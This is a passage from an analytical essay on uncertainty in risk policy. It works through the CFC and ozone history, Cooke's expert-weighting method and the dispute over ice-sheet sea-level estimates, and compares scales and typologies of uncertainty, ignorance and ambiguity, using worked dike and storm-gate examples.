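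What they expected was a gradual thinning. In 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported large losses of ozone over Antarctica in spring, which nobody had predicted. (By the 1990s these losses reached 60 to 70 per cent, according to the European Environment Agency.) The measurements established the loss itself, but its cause was open to dispute. Some researchers blamed chlorine and others a change in the winds. The two hazards therefore stood at different levels:

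| Date | Gradual thinning of the ozone layer by CFCs | Severe spring loss over Antarctica |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1974 | Total ignorance | Total ignorance |
| 1974 | Scenario uncertainty | Total ignorance |
| 1985 | Statistical uncertainty about the measured chemistry; scenario uncertainty about future emissions | Statistical uncertainty about the size of the loss; recognized ignorance of its cause |

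Precaution could begin only in 1974, once there was a specific hypothesis to act on. The United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978, according to a University of Leicester timeline. In 1987, 24 nations and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol to control the compounds. The Open University notes that they signed before there was evidence linking the Antarctic loss to CFCs. Schummer (2020), in *The Chemical Prediction of Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, presents the work of Rowland and Molina as a moral model of how scientists should foresee hazards. They predicted the harm before anyone had observed it, but some forty years after CFCs went on sale. Farman, in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, attributed the escape to "good fortune rather than good judgement".

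The best candidate for a general measure that could have helped sooner is a limit on exposure. The European Environment Agency recommends treating persistence, a chemical's tendency to last, as a predictor of harm, and the makers of CFCs knew that their product was stable. A rule against releasing large amounts of any long-lived synthetic gas would have allowed sealed refrigerators but not spray cans, and regulators could have applied it without knowing about the danger to ozone. This proposal relies partly on hindsight, because the rule would also have restricted harmless gases. Banning such gases altogether might have kept ammonia in use, along with the injuries it caused.

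The agency also recommends having fewer technological monopolies. If more alternatives to CFCs had been on the market, emissions would have been lower and CFCs would have been easier to phase out, provided that the alternatives did not also release chlorine in the stratosphere.

Outside reviewers could not have warned the first makers of CFCs, but by 1971 they might have helped. Scientists were already worried that supersonic airliners such as Concorde would damage the ozone layer. If one of them had seen Lovelock's readings, they might have asked Rowland's question two or three years earlier, but no procedure connected research on CFCs with research on the ozone layer. The Lawrence Hall of Science traces the change in research to two chance conversations, one of which followed from a meeting between Lovelock and the head of Du Pont's CFC laboratory.

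Surveillance helped twice, first through Lovelock's detector and then through the ozone readings that British scientists had been taking in Antarctica since the 1950s, long before anyone suspected CFCs of damaging ozone. Spare capacity did not help, because the ozone layer has no backup and nobody could collect the CFCs once they were in the air.

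## The view that probability serves at every level

In 1974 nobody had records from which to calculate the chance that CFCs would thin the ozone layer. At that level of uncertainty, most people who devise uncertainty scales would have an analyst set probabilities aside and use scenarios or precaution instead. Bayesians disagree because they treat a probability as a person's degree of belief, which the person revises as evidence arrives. A chemist could hold such a belief about CFCs in 1974 as well as in 1985. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft and the research institute Resources for the Future, argues this view bluntly in *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change* (Cooke, 2014). He complains that "deep uncertainty" has become an excuse for not quantifying what one doesn't know.

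### From bets to a single probability

Cooke starts from a theorem that Leonard Savage published in 1954. Suppose someone can choose between two lottery tickets. One pays $10,000 if France wins the next football World Cup and $100 otherwise, and the other pays the same sums on a win by the United States. If she prefers the French ticket, she evidently thinks a French win more probable. Savage set out conditions that a reasonable person's preferences should meet. In simplified form, the main ones are:

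- She can compare any two such tickets, and if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C.
- Changing the prizes does not change her preference, as long as the larger prize stays the larger.
- Adding the same third event to both tickets does not change it either. If she prefers France to the United States, she prefers "France or Belgium" to "the United States or Belgium".
- She can divide the possibilities into a large number of small events.

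Savage proved that anyone who meets all his conditions chooses as if she had exactly one probability for each event. An analyst can find that probability with a wheel of fortune. Suppose a glaciologist would rather bet on ice cliffs collapsing this century than on the pointer stopping in a sector that covers 19 per cent of the wheel, but would rather bet on a 21 per cent sector than on the collapse. Her probability of collapse is then about 20 per cent.

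She does not need to understand the ice to do this. The figure describes her beliefs, not Antarctica, so Cooke thinks it confused to say that "we don't know the probability distribution", as though the distribution were an undiscovered fact about the ice. Van der Sluijs and colleagues held that one cannot specify even a degree of belief at the scenario level, and they could reply that she might have said 40 per cent on another day. Savage assumed that she has a settled preference between any two tickets, but she may not have one on a subject she barely understands.

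Cooke concedes that the method fails for events the bettor controls. He would rather bet $10 on a coin toss than on cleaning his cellar next week, but with $1 million at stake he would bet on the cellar, and then presumably clean it. By the same reasoning, a government can use bets to find its probability for other countries' emissions, but not for a law it is about to pass itself.

### Knight's meaning and the cost of words

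Many economists, including Nicholas Stern, cite Knight for the view that some uncertainties lie beyond probability. Cooke replies that they missed Knight's next chapter, where Knight wrote that risk and uncertainty could also be called "objective" and "subjective" probability. Cooke concludes that Knight's uncertainty was subjective probability, which Knight could not measure because Frank Ramsey did not devise a way to do so until 1926. Knight also considered judging a businessman's opinion by grouping it with the same man's decisions in all sorts of other situations, which comes close to Cooke's method for judging experts.

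The passage shows that Knight thought people hold degrees of belief about uncertain things. It doesn't show that he would have accepted a single precise number for each degree of belief, which requires conditions like Savage's. In any case, what Knight meant does not determine which methods work.

Cooke contrasts deep uncertainty with "shallow" uncertainty, which comes from undefined terms and careless wording. His example is the interest rate that economists use to weigh future losses against present costs, as van Dantzig did with *r*. A common formula for this rate adds society's impatience to the product of its aversion to risk and the growth of consumption. Some economists treat the impatience and the aversion as policy choices, some infer them from data, and others give them probability distributions. Cooke argues that nobody can meaningfully be uncertain about these quantities until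 economists agree on how one would measure them.

Some disagreements about ice may also be shallow. The glaciologist who puts the chance of collapse at 20 per cent may be thinking of a whole coast, while the one who puts it at 70 per cent may be thinking of a single cliff. A bet would expose this, because they would first have to agree on what counts as winning.

Verbal grades also make it hard to combine findings. In 2010 the US National Research Council based a conclusion about climate change on six statements, each with "high" or "very high" confidence, meaning a chance of at least 8 or 9 in 10. Cooke asks how likely it is that all six are true. If each has a chance of 0.8, the answer could be anything from 0 to 0.8. It is 0.8 if the statements are either all true or all false. It is 0 if at least one statement is false in every case, which is possible because each is false a fifth of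 the time and five fifths that don't overlap cover all cases. If the statements are independent, it is 0.8⁶, or about 0.26.

Giving an exact figure for each statement does not solve this problem, because the range from 0 to 0.8 remains. The council would also have had to judge how the statements depend on one another. Still, someone who calculates with probabilities will notice that this judgement is missing, while someone who combines six "high confidences" by intuition probably won't.

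### Testing experts on questions with known answers

Savage's conditions require consistency, not accuracy. Someone who is certain that the sea will fall by ten metres can meet every one of them. Cooke therefore tests experts before relying on them. His version of structured expert judgement, which he calls the Classical Model, works as follows:

1. Analysts write test questions from the experts' own field. The analysts know the answers, or soon will, but the experts do not.
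2. For each test question and each question of real interest, every expert gives three values. She should think that the truth has a 5 per cent chance of lying below the first, a 50 per cent chance of lying below the second and a 95 per cent chance of lying below the third.
3. The analysts score her calibration, which is how well those percentages match the true answers.
4. They score her information, which is how narrowly she concentrates her probability.
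5. They multiply the two scores to get her weight, give no weight to experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off, and average the remaining experts' distributions.

The three values divide the possible answers into four bins, which should hold 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the true values. Suppose that on ten questions an expert gets 2, 3, 3 and 2 true values in the four bins. With *n* questions, a share *s* of true values in each bin and an expected share *p*, the test statistic is 2*n* times the sum of *s* ln(*s*/*p*) over the bins. Here that is

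20 × [2 × 0.2 ln(0.2/0.05) + 2 × 0.3 ln(0.3/0.45)] ≈ 6.2.

Analysts compare this with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of bins. The distribution exceeds 6.2 about 10 per cent of the time, so her calibration score is about 0.10. Roughly speaking, a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly one time in ten. With counts of 1, 4, 4 and 1, she would have scored 0.83.

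The test is lenient with so few questions. Four of her ten 90 per cent ranges missed the true value, and an expert with accurate ranges would miss four or more only about 1.3 per cent of the time. Yet a score of 0.10 is above the 5 per cent threshold below which statisticians conventionally reject a hypothesis.

The information score compares her answers with an even spread. Suppose the plausible values run from 0 to 100 and she answers 10, 30 and 50. Her answers divide the range into bins that take up 10, 20, 20 and 50 per cent of it. Adding up *p* ln(*p*/*w*) over the bins, where *p* is the probability assigned to each bin and *w* is its width as a share of the range, gives 0.58. Someone who answers 5, 50 and 95 matches the even spread and scores 0. The analysts average these scores over all the questions.

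If her average is 0.58, her combined score is 0.10 × 0.58, or 0.058. A colleague with a calibration of 0.83 and information of 0.20 scores 0.166 and gets about 74 per cent of the weight. If she puts the chance of a metre of sea-level rise at 5 per cent and he puts it at 20 per cent, the pooled figure is 16 per cent.

Calibration usually matters far more than information because it varies so much. In a panel of 13 computer security specialists described by Cooke, the best expert's 90 per cent ranges contained nine of ten true values, for a score of 0.314, while the worst expert's contained one, for a score of 0.000000054. Experts cannot expect to gain by faking caution or confidence, since in the long run each expert's expected score is highest when she states what she believes.

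### How well experts do

Psychologists have long found that people are overconfident. In many studies, between 40 and 60 per cent of true values fell outside people's estimated ranges, when only 10 per cent should have. Specialists in their own fields often do badly too. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, reviewed 33 applications of the Classical Model from 2006 to March 2015 and found that less than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. According to Cooke, weighting experts by reputation, measured by how often other scientists cite them, worked about as well as weighting them equally, and worse than weighting them by their test results.

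Eggstaff and colleagues tested whether the weights help on new questions by reanalysing data from 62 expert panels. They calculated weights from some of each panel's test questions and used them to predict the rest, for every possible split. Cooke reports that performance weights beat equal weights in 45 of the 62 panels, and that the combined score was on average about two and a half times as high. Other researchers, who left out one question at a time, got less clear results. Robert Clemen found performance weights ahead in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance, and Lin and Cheng found no significant difference across 40 studies. Cooke objects that leaving out a single question biases the comparison, because it shifts weight towards the experts who answered that question badly.

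A larger body of data, from 530 experts and 580 test questions, supports asking experts for ranges instead of single best guesses. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, compared several ways of arriving at one prediction. Pooling the experts' full distributions and taking the middle of the result was 46 per cent better than combining their middle values directly, and weighting the experts by performance raised the improvement to 65 per cent. Averaging more single guesses may not help. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that their errors appear to have very fat tails, meaning that huge errors are too common for an average to settle reliably.

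This is a better record than most methods for deep uncertainty have. But nearly all of it comes from questions that could be answered within the life of a study. Applying it to the year 2100 assumes that experts who judge those questions well also judge distant ones well.

### Thirteen experts on the ice sheets

The ice sheets are a good test of that assumption, since most scales place them well beyond statistical uncertainty. For *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise*, Bamber and Aspinall (2013) invited 26 leading experts in 2010. Fourteen replied, and 13 of them answered the same questions again in 2012. The experts estimated how fast each of the ice sheets of Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica would be raising sea level in 2100. Bamber and Aspinall weighted the answers using four test questions, fitted a smooth curve to each ice sheet and combined the curves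 in a Monte Carlo analysis, with assumed correlations between the sheets.

The median rate was 5.4 millimetres a year in 2100. Bamber and Aspinall assumed that the rate climbs in a straight line from 0.9 millimetres a year, and obtained a median sea-level rise from the ice of 29 centimetres between 2010 and 2100, with a 90 per cent range from 10 to 84. Our dike-planner could put that distribution into her model, which until now she had run only with and without collapsing cliffs.

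The pooled range conceals much disagreement among the experts. Cooke reports that, for Greenland alone, the level they gave only a 5 per cent chance of being exceeded ranged from 15 to 120 centimetres, depending on the expert. The pooled figure also depended heavily on the choice of weights. It was about 80 centimetres with equal weights and close to 30 with performance weights.

The climate scientists de Vries and van de Wal (2015), in *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise*, thought the published result hid too much of the experts' disagreement. They showed that the upper end also depended on choices the experts had not made. Fitting a curve exactly through the pooled answers raised the top of the range from 84 to 117 centimetres, and changing the curve's minimum moved it to 70. When they weighted all 13 experts equally and kept track of the disagreement,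 they got 53 centimetres, with the middle half of the results between 38 and 77. They wrote that if experts differ this widely, "we do not know" is not far from the truth.

Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, pointed out that their critics had wrongly supposed that the experts' ratings of themselves affected the weights. They also criticized the alternative method because it averages the experts' percentiles instead of their probabilities. Suppose one expert is nearly sure of a rise between 10 and 20 centimetres and another of a rise between 80 and 90. Averaging their percentiles gives a range from 45 to 55, which both consider almost impossible, while averaging their probabilities keeps both original ranges as possibilities. When Bamber and colleagues tried percentile averaging on 33 panels, it failed the usual test of accuracy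 in 18.

De Vries and van de Wal (2016), in *Response to commentary by J. L. Bamber, W. P. Aspinall*, accepted that "consensus" was a poor name for what they had calculated and said they did not question the Classical Model itself. But they pointed out that only 5 of the 13 experts carried any real weight, and that they could not reproduce the pooled averages from the published data. Bamber and Aspinall also had not asked the experts for the total rise by 2100, so they could not check the total they calculated from the rates against the experts' own answers.

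Bamber and colleagues have the stronger argument about averaging, but their critics are right about the upper tail. Four test questions can separate experts only crudely. Under the score described above, an expert with one true value in each bin, and so two misses out of four, would get 0.25, while an expert with two values in each of the middle bins would get 0.84. A planner who needs the level with a 5 per cent chance of being exceeded should therefore plan for a figure between 70 and 120 centimetres, the range that de Vries and van de Wal found consistent with the experts' answers. She would still learn more from that range than from two unweighted scenarios.

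More research did not narrow the range. A later elicitation, *Ice sheet contributions to future sea level rise from structured expert judgment*, gave a median contribution of 26 centimetres by 2100 if the world warms by 2 °C, with a 5 per cent chance of more than 81 centimetres. For 5 °C of warming, the median was 51 centimetres, with a 5 per cent chance of more than 178. It attributed the experts' growing uncertainty mainly to the movement of the ice.

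### The list that Savage takes for granted

Savage's theory has a bettor choose between events on a list, and it assumes that one of them will turn out to be true. In *Cynefin*, a Bayesian's reflection on the limits of the approach, French (2017) recalls how much this assumption worried Savage. Savage thought it "utterly ridiculous" to plan a whole life against every conceivable state of the world, and noted that people cannot even plan a picnic that way. They have to reason within a "small world", a simplified part of reality. He admitted that he could not formulate criteria for choosing one.

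An analyst can complete any list of hypotheses by adding "something else", which philosophers of science call the catch-all hypothesis. She can even give it a sensible probability, for example with the Good–Turing estimate, which gave a 6 per cent chance that the water board's next incident would be of a new kind. But she will have trouble updating her probabilities when evidence arrives. A Bayesian revises the probability of each hypothesis according to how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, and "something else" is too vague for her to work that out.

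Suppose she gives 60 per cent to stable ice cliffs, 30 per cent to collapsing ones and 10 per cent to something else. Satellites then show a sudden retreat of the ice, which had a 2 per cent chance if the cliffs are stable and a 10 per cent chance if they are collapsing. The odds between these two were 2 to 1 in favour of stability and are now 5 to 2 in favour of collapse. To update the probability of "something else", she must also say how likely the retreat was under it. If she says 1 per cent, that probability falls to about 2 per cent, but if she says 50 per cent, it rises to about 54. She has no grounds for either figure, so she can still compare the two hypotheses she has named but cannot say how likely either is overall.

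A Bayesian can answer that when evidence fits none of the named hypotheses, one should look for new ones. That is sound advice, and researchers did something similar after 1985, when they proposed rival explanations for the ozone loss over Antarctica. But the Bayesian calculation does not include inventing an explanation. Helgeson notes that some theorists have proposed rules for redistributing probability when someone slightly changes the list of hypotheses, and for representing a person's awareness that her list is incomplete. These rules help her adjust after a surprise, but they do not supply the missing prediction beforehand.

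### Ellsberg's urn

Other critics reject Savage's conditions even where the list is complete. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg imagined an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather bet on red than on black. Most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that red is more probable than black, and the second implies the reverse. Adding yellow to both bets reverses the preference, which violates the condition illustrated earlier with Belgium.

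Cooke treats such choices as mistakes, like errors in logic. He cites a 1968 finding by MacCrimmon that business executives willingly corrected their violations of the conditions once aware of them.

The choices can also be deliberate. A cautious person might judge each bet by its lowest possible chance of winning. That chance is one third for red and zero for black, since there may be no black balls. It is two thirds for "black or yellow" but only one third for "red or yellow". She makes the choices Ellsberg described, and her reason is that adding yellow to black removes all doubt about the odds, while adding it to red introduces some. In effect she holds a set of probabilities instead of one, an approach that Helgeson lists among decision theory's responses to deeper uncertainty.

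Bayesians answer that if she may choose her colour, she can toss a coin between black and yellow, which gives her a one in three chance of winning whatever the mixture, the same as red. She then has no reason to avoid the unknown balls. This fails if someone else has fixed the colour, perhaps after filling the urn. Similarly, a government cannot choose by coin toss which ice sheet it faces.

Cooke has a more practical objection to sets of probabilities. An expert who says that the chance of a metre of sea-level rise lies between 0.1 and 0.5 still has to give two precise numbers. Analysts can at least score a single probability distribution, whatever its philosophical merits, but if they have no way to tell good intervals from bad ones, they can combine several experts' intervals however they please.

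### Probabilities inside scenarios

Simon French began as a convinced Bayesian and has since softened. He still thinks Bayesian analysis is right wherever people understand cause and effect well enough to build a model. Before that point, he writes in *Cynefin*, the plausible probabilities within a group may run from practically 0 to practically 1, and an analysis that includes them settles little. He recommends fixing the deepest uncertainties at "interesting" values in several scenarios, doing a full Bayesian analysis within each, and leaving the comparison between scenarios mostly to discussion. (Robust decision making, by contrast, leaves probabilities to the end.)

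The three dikes show how this differs from Cooke's approach. Suppose that without a collapse of the ice, the sea rises by 0.3 metres with a probability of 0.65 and by 0.8 metres otherwise. With a collapse, it rises by 0.8 metres with a probability of 0.3 and by 1.5 metres otherwise. The expected costs, building and damage together, are:

| Dike | Without a collapse | With a collapse |
|---|---|---|
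| Low | 2.4 | 10.6 |
| Medium | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| High | 4.0 | 4.0 |

French's analyst can dismiss the low dike, which costs more than the medium one in both scenarios, and leave the minister to weigh up the other two. Cooke's analyst would also ask for the probability of a collapse, because the high dike is cheaper on average if that probability exceeds about 48 per cent. The first glaciologist puts it at 20 per cent and the second at 70. Weighting their estimates equally gives 45 per cent, which favours the medium dike. If the second glaciologist did well enough on test questions to get 60 per cent of the weight, the figure would be 50 per cent and the government would build the high dike.

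Cooke defends such a step as "rational consensus". The experts agree to the method of combining their judgements before they know the result, and anyone who withdraws afterwards has to show that the method was unscientific, not just that the result is unwelcome. This is fairer than letting the minister pick the glaciologist she likes. But when small differences in the experts' weights would change the decision, four or even ten test questions are a weak basis for it, and French's minister at least knows that she is making a judgement.

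French's compromise has its own problems. French points out that scenarios, unlike Savage's small worlds, need not include what will really happen, so data may never lead people with different starting views to agree. Decision-makers also find it hard to judge consistently within a scenario they don't believe in.

### What would settle the dispute

Researchers could test part of the disagreement. They could sort test questions by level of uncertainty before anyone knows the answers, then compare how well experts do at each level. If the experts who are accurate at the statistical level are also accurate at the scenario level, there would be good reason to trust Cooke's weights where people need them most. If not, a good score on known quantities would be no reason to favour one glaciologist's view of the year 2100. Forecasts of the ice in 2030 and 2040 could be checked within a working lifetime,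 and forecasts of AI progress even sooner.

Accurate probabilities would not prove that planners who use them make better decisions. Testing that would require separate teams to plan for the same problems, some using pooled probabilities and others looking for robust plans. Researchers would then compare the costs once the outcomes were known. They would need dozens of problems, because a good plan can fail in any one case through bad luck.

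No experiment of this kind could show whether the cautious bettor at Ellsberg's urn is irrational, because she and the Bayesian agree about the balls and disagree about how consistent a reasonable person has to be. Such experiments also could not cover dangers of which everyone is totally ignorant, because nobody could write the test questions.

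## The view that ignorance is not the end of a scale

Bayesians and deep-uncertainty planners disagree about how far along the scale probabilities remain useful. Other critics doubt there is a single scale. Some would replace it with several separate conditions, and others would add a second rating for the quality of the evidence.

### Being certain and being right

Norton and colleagues pointed out that level is the only dimension of the 2003 paper's matrix whose classes are ordered. They thought this order fails if uncertainty means how confident someone is, as it does for many people. Someone who is certain may be wrong, and total ignorance is not a degree of confidence, because nobody can feel unsure about something that has never occurred to them.

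Lovelock's remark that CFCs posed "no conceivable hazard" illustrates the problem. His confidence put him close to determinism, while his knowledge of what they did to ozone put him at total ignorance. *Exploring the quality of evidence for complex and contested policy decisions* (van der Sluijs, Petersen and colleagues, 2008), which shares two authors with the 2003 paper, describes something similar in environmental disputes, where every side may be completely certain, though they cannot all be right.

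The definition of uncertainty in the 2003 paper can be used to answer this. Walker and colleagues defined it as a departure from complete determinism, which depends on what people know, regardless of what they feel. By that definition, Lovelock belongs only at total ignorance. The definition also suits the levels from statistical uncertainty to recognized ignorance. An analyst can work out which of these levels she is at by checking whether she has statistics, or at least a sound basis for scenarios.

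Analysts cannot classify themselves as totally ignorant. An observer has to do it, usually years later, and the label applies to something missing from the analysis. Van Dantzig could describe storm tides statistically but was totally ignorant of the danger from Antarctica. Both affect how high the sea will stand in 2100, so his forecast has no single level of uncertainty. The levels that analysts can assign also occur together. When van der Sluijs and colleagues filled in a matrix for the health risks of fine particles in the air, they entered several sources of uncertainty under two levels at once.

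In their reply, Krayer von Krauss and colleagues treated the objection as a complaint about imprecise definitions and did not use this answer. They explained that they had kept the definitions broad so that different disciplines could fit their own meanings into them, but conceded that broad definitions make the framework hard to apply consistently.

This answers the charge of vagueness but not the objection about order, since ignorance could be defined more sharply and still not belong on the scale. The order hardly matters for identifying and communicating uncertainties, the purpose they claimed for the matrix, because an analyst can use the levels as a checklist. It matters when people rely on it, for example by following the rule that a group should work at the deepest level any member proposes. Recognized ignorance can reasonably stand at the end of a scale of what an analyst can state,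 but total ignorance is better handled as a separate question about what might be missing from her list.

### Descriptions that do not fit on one line

The bounds and three-way sorting that Norton and colleagues mentioned as alternatives to a probability distribution belong to a longer series. The series continues with fuzzy sets, which grade each value from possible to impossible, and then histograms and probability density functions, which show how often, or with what probability, each value occurs. Norton and colleagues were willing to call this a "one-dimensional spectrum", but they argued that it leaves out descriptions that differ in kind.

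Their example uses sets of several quantities, but the same thing happens with one. Suppose an analyst reads that a dike sinks by 0.7 metres a century, "plus or minus 0.2". The 0.2 could be a hard bound or a standard deviation. If it is a hard bound, the rate lies between 0.5 and 0.9 metres, and its standard deviation cannot exceed 0.2. If it is a standard deviation, it sets no bounds on the rate, and for all she knows, there is a chance of up to 1 per cent that the rate is 2 metres or more from the average.

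Fitting a density function to a sample usually discards the sample size, which can matter a great deal if the sample was small, so the function is often a less complete description than it appears. A description in words is harder to calculate with, but it can include the sample size, the conditions of the measurements and anything else that seems relevant.

### Wynne's four conditions

Brian Wynne, a sociologist of science at Lancaster University, published a different classification in 1992. As *The fallacy of evidence based policy* (2015) reproduces it, he distinguished four conditions:

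- Risk: people know the odds.
- Uncertainty: they do not know the odds, but may know the main factors involved.
- Ignorance: they do not know what they do not know.
- Indeterminacy: the chains of cause and effect are still open.

In *False Dogmas of Science in Understanding, and Practising, the Precautionary Principle*, Wynne (2019) added ambiguity, which concerns what an issue means to people, and called the whole set "incommensurate dimensions". He complained that officials usually reduce all of them to risk and that, when they do admit to uncertainty, they assume more research of the same kind will soon bring the matter under control.

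The 2003 paper uses "indeterminacy" for ignorance that no research can remove, which puts it near the far end of the scale. But Wynne's indeterminacy can underlie a well-measured risk. In a 1992 passage quoted in *The fallacy of evidence based policy*, he argued that scientists can define a risk only by "freezing" its surroundings, which may turn out differently in real life. For example, he asked whether people would maintain and inspect a risky technology to high standards once it had spread around the world.

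Suppose a pump in a polder fails to start once in 1,000 attempts if engineers service it every year, and once in 20 if nobody does. The first figure may come from excellent data, but it holds only while the servicing continues. A Bayesian would put a probability on neglect. If that is 10 per cent, the chance of failure rises to about 0.6 per cent, six times the original figure. This is a clear improvement, but a defender of Wynne could answer that later governments have yet to decide whether to pay for the servicing, and that the analysis may influence them. A government that hears how reliable the pump is may cut the budget. Cooke conceded a related point, that bets do not reveal probabilities for events the bettor controls.

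Wynne's list also includes the claim that ignorance increases as people make commitments based on what they already know. Experience with CFCs in refrigerators reduced uncertainty about their safety in that use. It also encouraged manufacturers to put them in spray cans, so more and more depended on their effect on ozone, which nobody had asked about. Wynne allowed for uncertainty to fall while ignorance grows, which cannot be drawn as movement in one direction along a line.

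Taken literally, the claim is only partly right about CFCs. As sales rose, people's ignorance about the ozone layer could lead to more damage, but they did not know less, so their level on a scale that measures only knowledge would have stayed the same. Some commitments, however, do create conditions that nobody has studied. If a town grows up behind a dike and its residents pump up groundwater, the land may sink in ways that engineers have no data on, because they tested the dike when it was surrounded by farms.

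Wynne accepts that nobody can measure ignorance precisely, but thinks people can tell when it is likely to be greater, such as when companies hurry to sell products based on immature science. He describes a 2001 public meeting in London where a government commission questioned the chair of ACRE, the British committee that advises on releases of genetically modified organisms. When asked whether people could reasonably worry about "unknown unknowns", the chair asked which ones. The chair declined to attach a warning about them to the committee's advice to ministers, on the grounds that scientists have to be specific.

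The chair had a point, since the same warning on every product would not help a minister choose between them. Wynne's observation about haste is more useful because haste varies from product to product. A committee can record how new the underlying science is and how quickly a company plans to expand, without naming any unknown danger.

### Stirling's table

Andy Stirling, a researcher on science policy, developed Wynne's conditions into a table with two axes. In Stirling, in *Inclusive deliberation and scientific expertise*, one axis shows whether people have some basis for probabilities, and the other shows whether they can define the outcomes well:

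| | Outcomes well defined | Outcomes poorly defined |
|---|---|---|
| Some basis for probabilities | Risk | Ambiguity |
| No basis for probabilities | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

Three of the cells resemble levels on the 2003 scale, but ambiguity has no counterpart there. Truthout's *Risky Advice*, a column that uses the same categories, gives nuclear power, genetically modified food and the Iraq War as examples of ambiguity. Their probability was not in doubt, since all three were happening, but people disagreed about whether they left the world better or worse.

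Suppose everyone agrees that the sea will top a low dike in one year out of ten and turn the meadows behind it into salt marsh. A farmer would count this as damage that a bird conservationist would welcome. On the 2003 scale, the uncertainty about the flooding is statistical, the mildest level that occurs in practice. Yet an analyst cannot simply multiply the probability by the loss, because the parties disagree about whether there is a loss.

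Defenders of the numbered scales can reply that these scales separately grade the weights people give to outcomes. On the scale in the 2019 book by Marchau and colleagues, the flood would be at level 2 and the weights at level 3 or 4. This accommodates the salt marsh, but the problem as a whole no longer has a single level, so the defenders in effect concede Stirling's point.

Undefined outcomes are a harder case. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, a document from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), calls the uncertainty of questions about them "literally unquantifiable". The salt marsh example avoids this difficulty because the odds apply to water topping the dike, which is well defined, and the dispute is about the marsh's value. But if an official asks for the probability of "ecological harm" without saying what counts as harm, EFSA is right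 that the question can't be answered with a number. Cooke would call this shallow uncertainty and ask the official to define the term. The ambiguity cell therefore covers both undefined outcomes, which better definitions can fix, and disagreements about value, which can remain even when the salt marsh is perfectly defined.

The conditions in Stirling's table form a partial order. Risk is the mildest and ignorance the most severe, but uncertainty and ambiguity cannot be ranked against each other, because each lacks something that the other has. The table is therefore an argument against ranking all four on a single line, but it still puts ignorance at the extreme. The objection of Norton and colleagues also applies to the table, since Lovelock would sincerely have put CFCs in the cell for risk.

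Researchers still disagree about whether ignorance is an extreme lack of knowledge or a qualitatively different condition. Kutej and Rass (2026) report both views in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, a review that started from about 370 publications. They treat ignorance separately on practical grounds, because many methods assume people can formalize at least part of what they know. Wynne's distinctions have also reached policy advice. The first of the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* is to acknowledge and respond to ignorance "as well as uncertainty and risk".

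### Rating the evidence as well as the uncertainty

Other researchers would keep some description of uncertainty but add a separate rating of what that description is based on. For example, the pedigree scores of Funtowicz and Ravetz are part of a notation called NUSAP (numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree). The numeral, unit and spread appear in any careful measurement, and the assessment is a judgement of how reliable the number is.

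The Norwegian risk researcher Terje Aven uses the term "strength of knowledge" for a similar idea. Sahlin and Troffaes write in *A note on EFSA’s ongoing efforts to increase transparency of uncertainty* that Aven and others, in a discussion paper for the Society for Risk Analysis, considered whether risk could be the assessor's uncertainty about events and their consequences, given her background knowledge and its strength. An assessor could judge that strength by asking how reasonable her assumptions are, how good the data are, whether other experts agree and how well anyone understands the mechanism.

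Suppose a government wants gates for its storm barriers and has two designs to choose from. Gate A has closed 10,000 times in storms and failed 100 times, so its chance of failure is 1 per cent. Gate B is new and has never closed in a storm. Engineers calculate that it will fail 0.5 per cent of the time, unless large waves make it vibrate, in which case it will fail 3 per cent of the time. The analyst puts the chance that waves have this effect at 20 per cent. Her probability that gate B fails is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3, which is also 1 per cent. In NUSAP the two might look like this, with pedigree scores out of 4 for theory, data, acceptance by peers and consensus:

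| | Gate A | Gate B |
|---|---|---|
| Numeral | 1 | 1 |
| Unit | Failures per 100 closures in a storm | Failures per 100 closures in a storm |
| Spread | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.5 or 3 |
| Assessment | High reliability | Low reliability |
| Pedigree | 3, 4, 4, 4 | 2, 2, 2, 1 |

For one closure of one gate, the analyst has no reason to prefer either design. If the government orders 100 gates and closes each of them once in the same storm, it should expect one failure with either design. But the chance of four or more failures is about 2 per cent for gate A and 7 per cent for gate B, because if one gate B vibrates, they all do. A test in a wave tank could also settle whether the waves have this effect, and would probably show that gate B is better.

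A Bayesian can obtain all of this from probabilities if she keeps the whole calculation and does not report only the final 1 per cent. She has little need for pedigree scores herself, since she knows where her numbers came from, but the minister does not. Even if the analyst gives the minister the full calculation, the minister will see a figure of 20 per cent for vibration but not that it was a guess, or that nobody has checked whether the gate can fail in some third way. Anyone who receives a probability from somebody else needs to know what it was conditional on. EFSA's draft guidance, as Sahlin and Troffaes describe it, likewise treated uncertainty as conditional on the assessors and the knowledge available to them, so that no single "true" uncertainty exists.

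Choosing between a pedigree score of 2 and a 3 takes judgement, and analysts cannot test the scores against known answers as Cooke tests his experts. No rule connects a score to a decision either. A minister who learns that gate B's pedigree is poor could order gate A, pay for the wave tank or do nothing. The scores help most in deciding whether to pay for the wave tank, because they show her which number further work might change.

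Rating the evidence need not replace the levels. The Dutch matrix has columns for both, and van der Sluijs and colleagues rated the knowledge about fine particles with a minus, a zero or a plus. Assessors can record that an estimate is statistical but poorly supported, such as the one Wemelsfelder's line gives at six metres.

### When research increases uncertainty

Both sides of the argument accept that research can increase uncertainty, as Walker and colleagues did in 2003. *The social amplification of risk framework* cites the US National Research Council for the same point. According to *The policy landscape and challenges of disaster risk financing*, Stirling holds that new knowledge often undermines what people thought they knew. If the levels form a scale, such research has either moved a problem to a deeper level or shown that it was already there.

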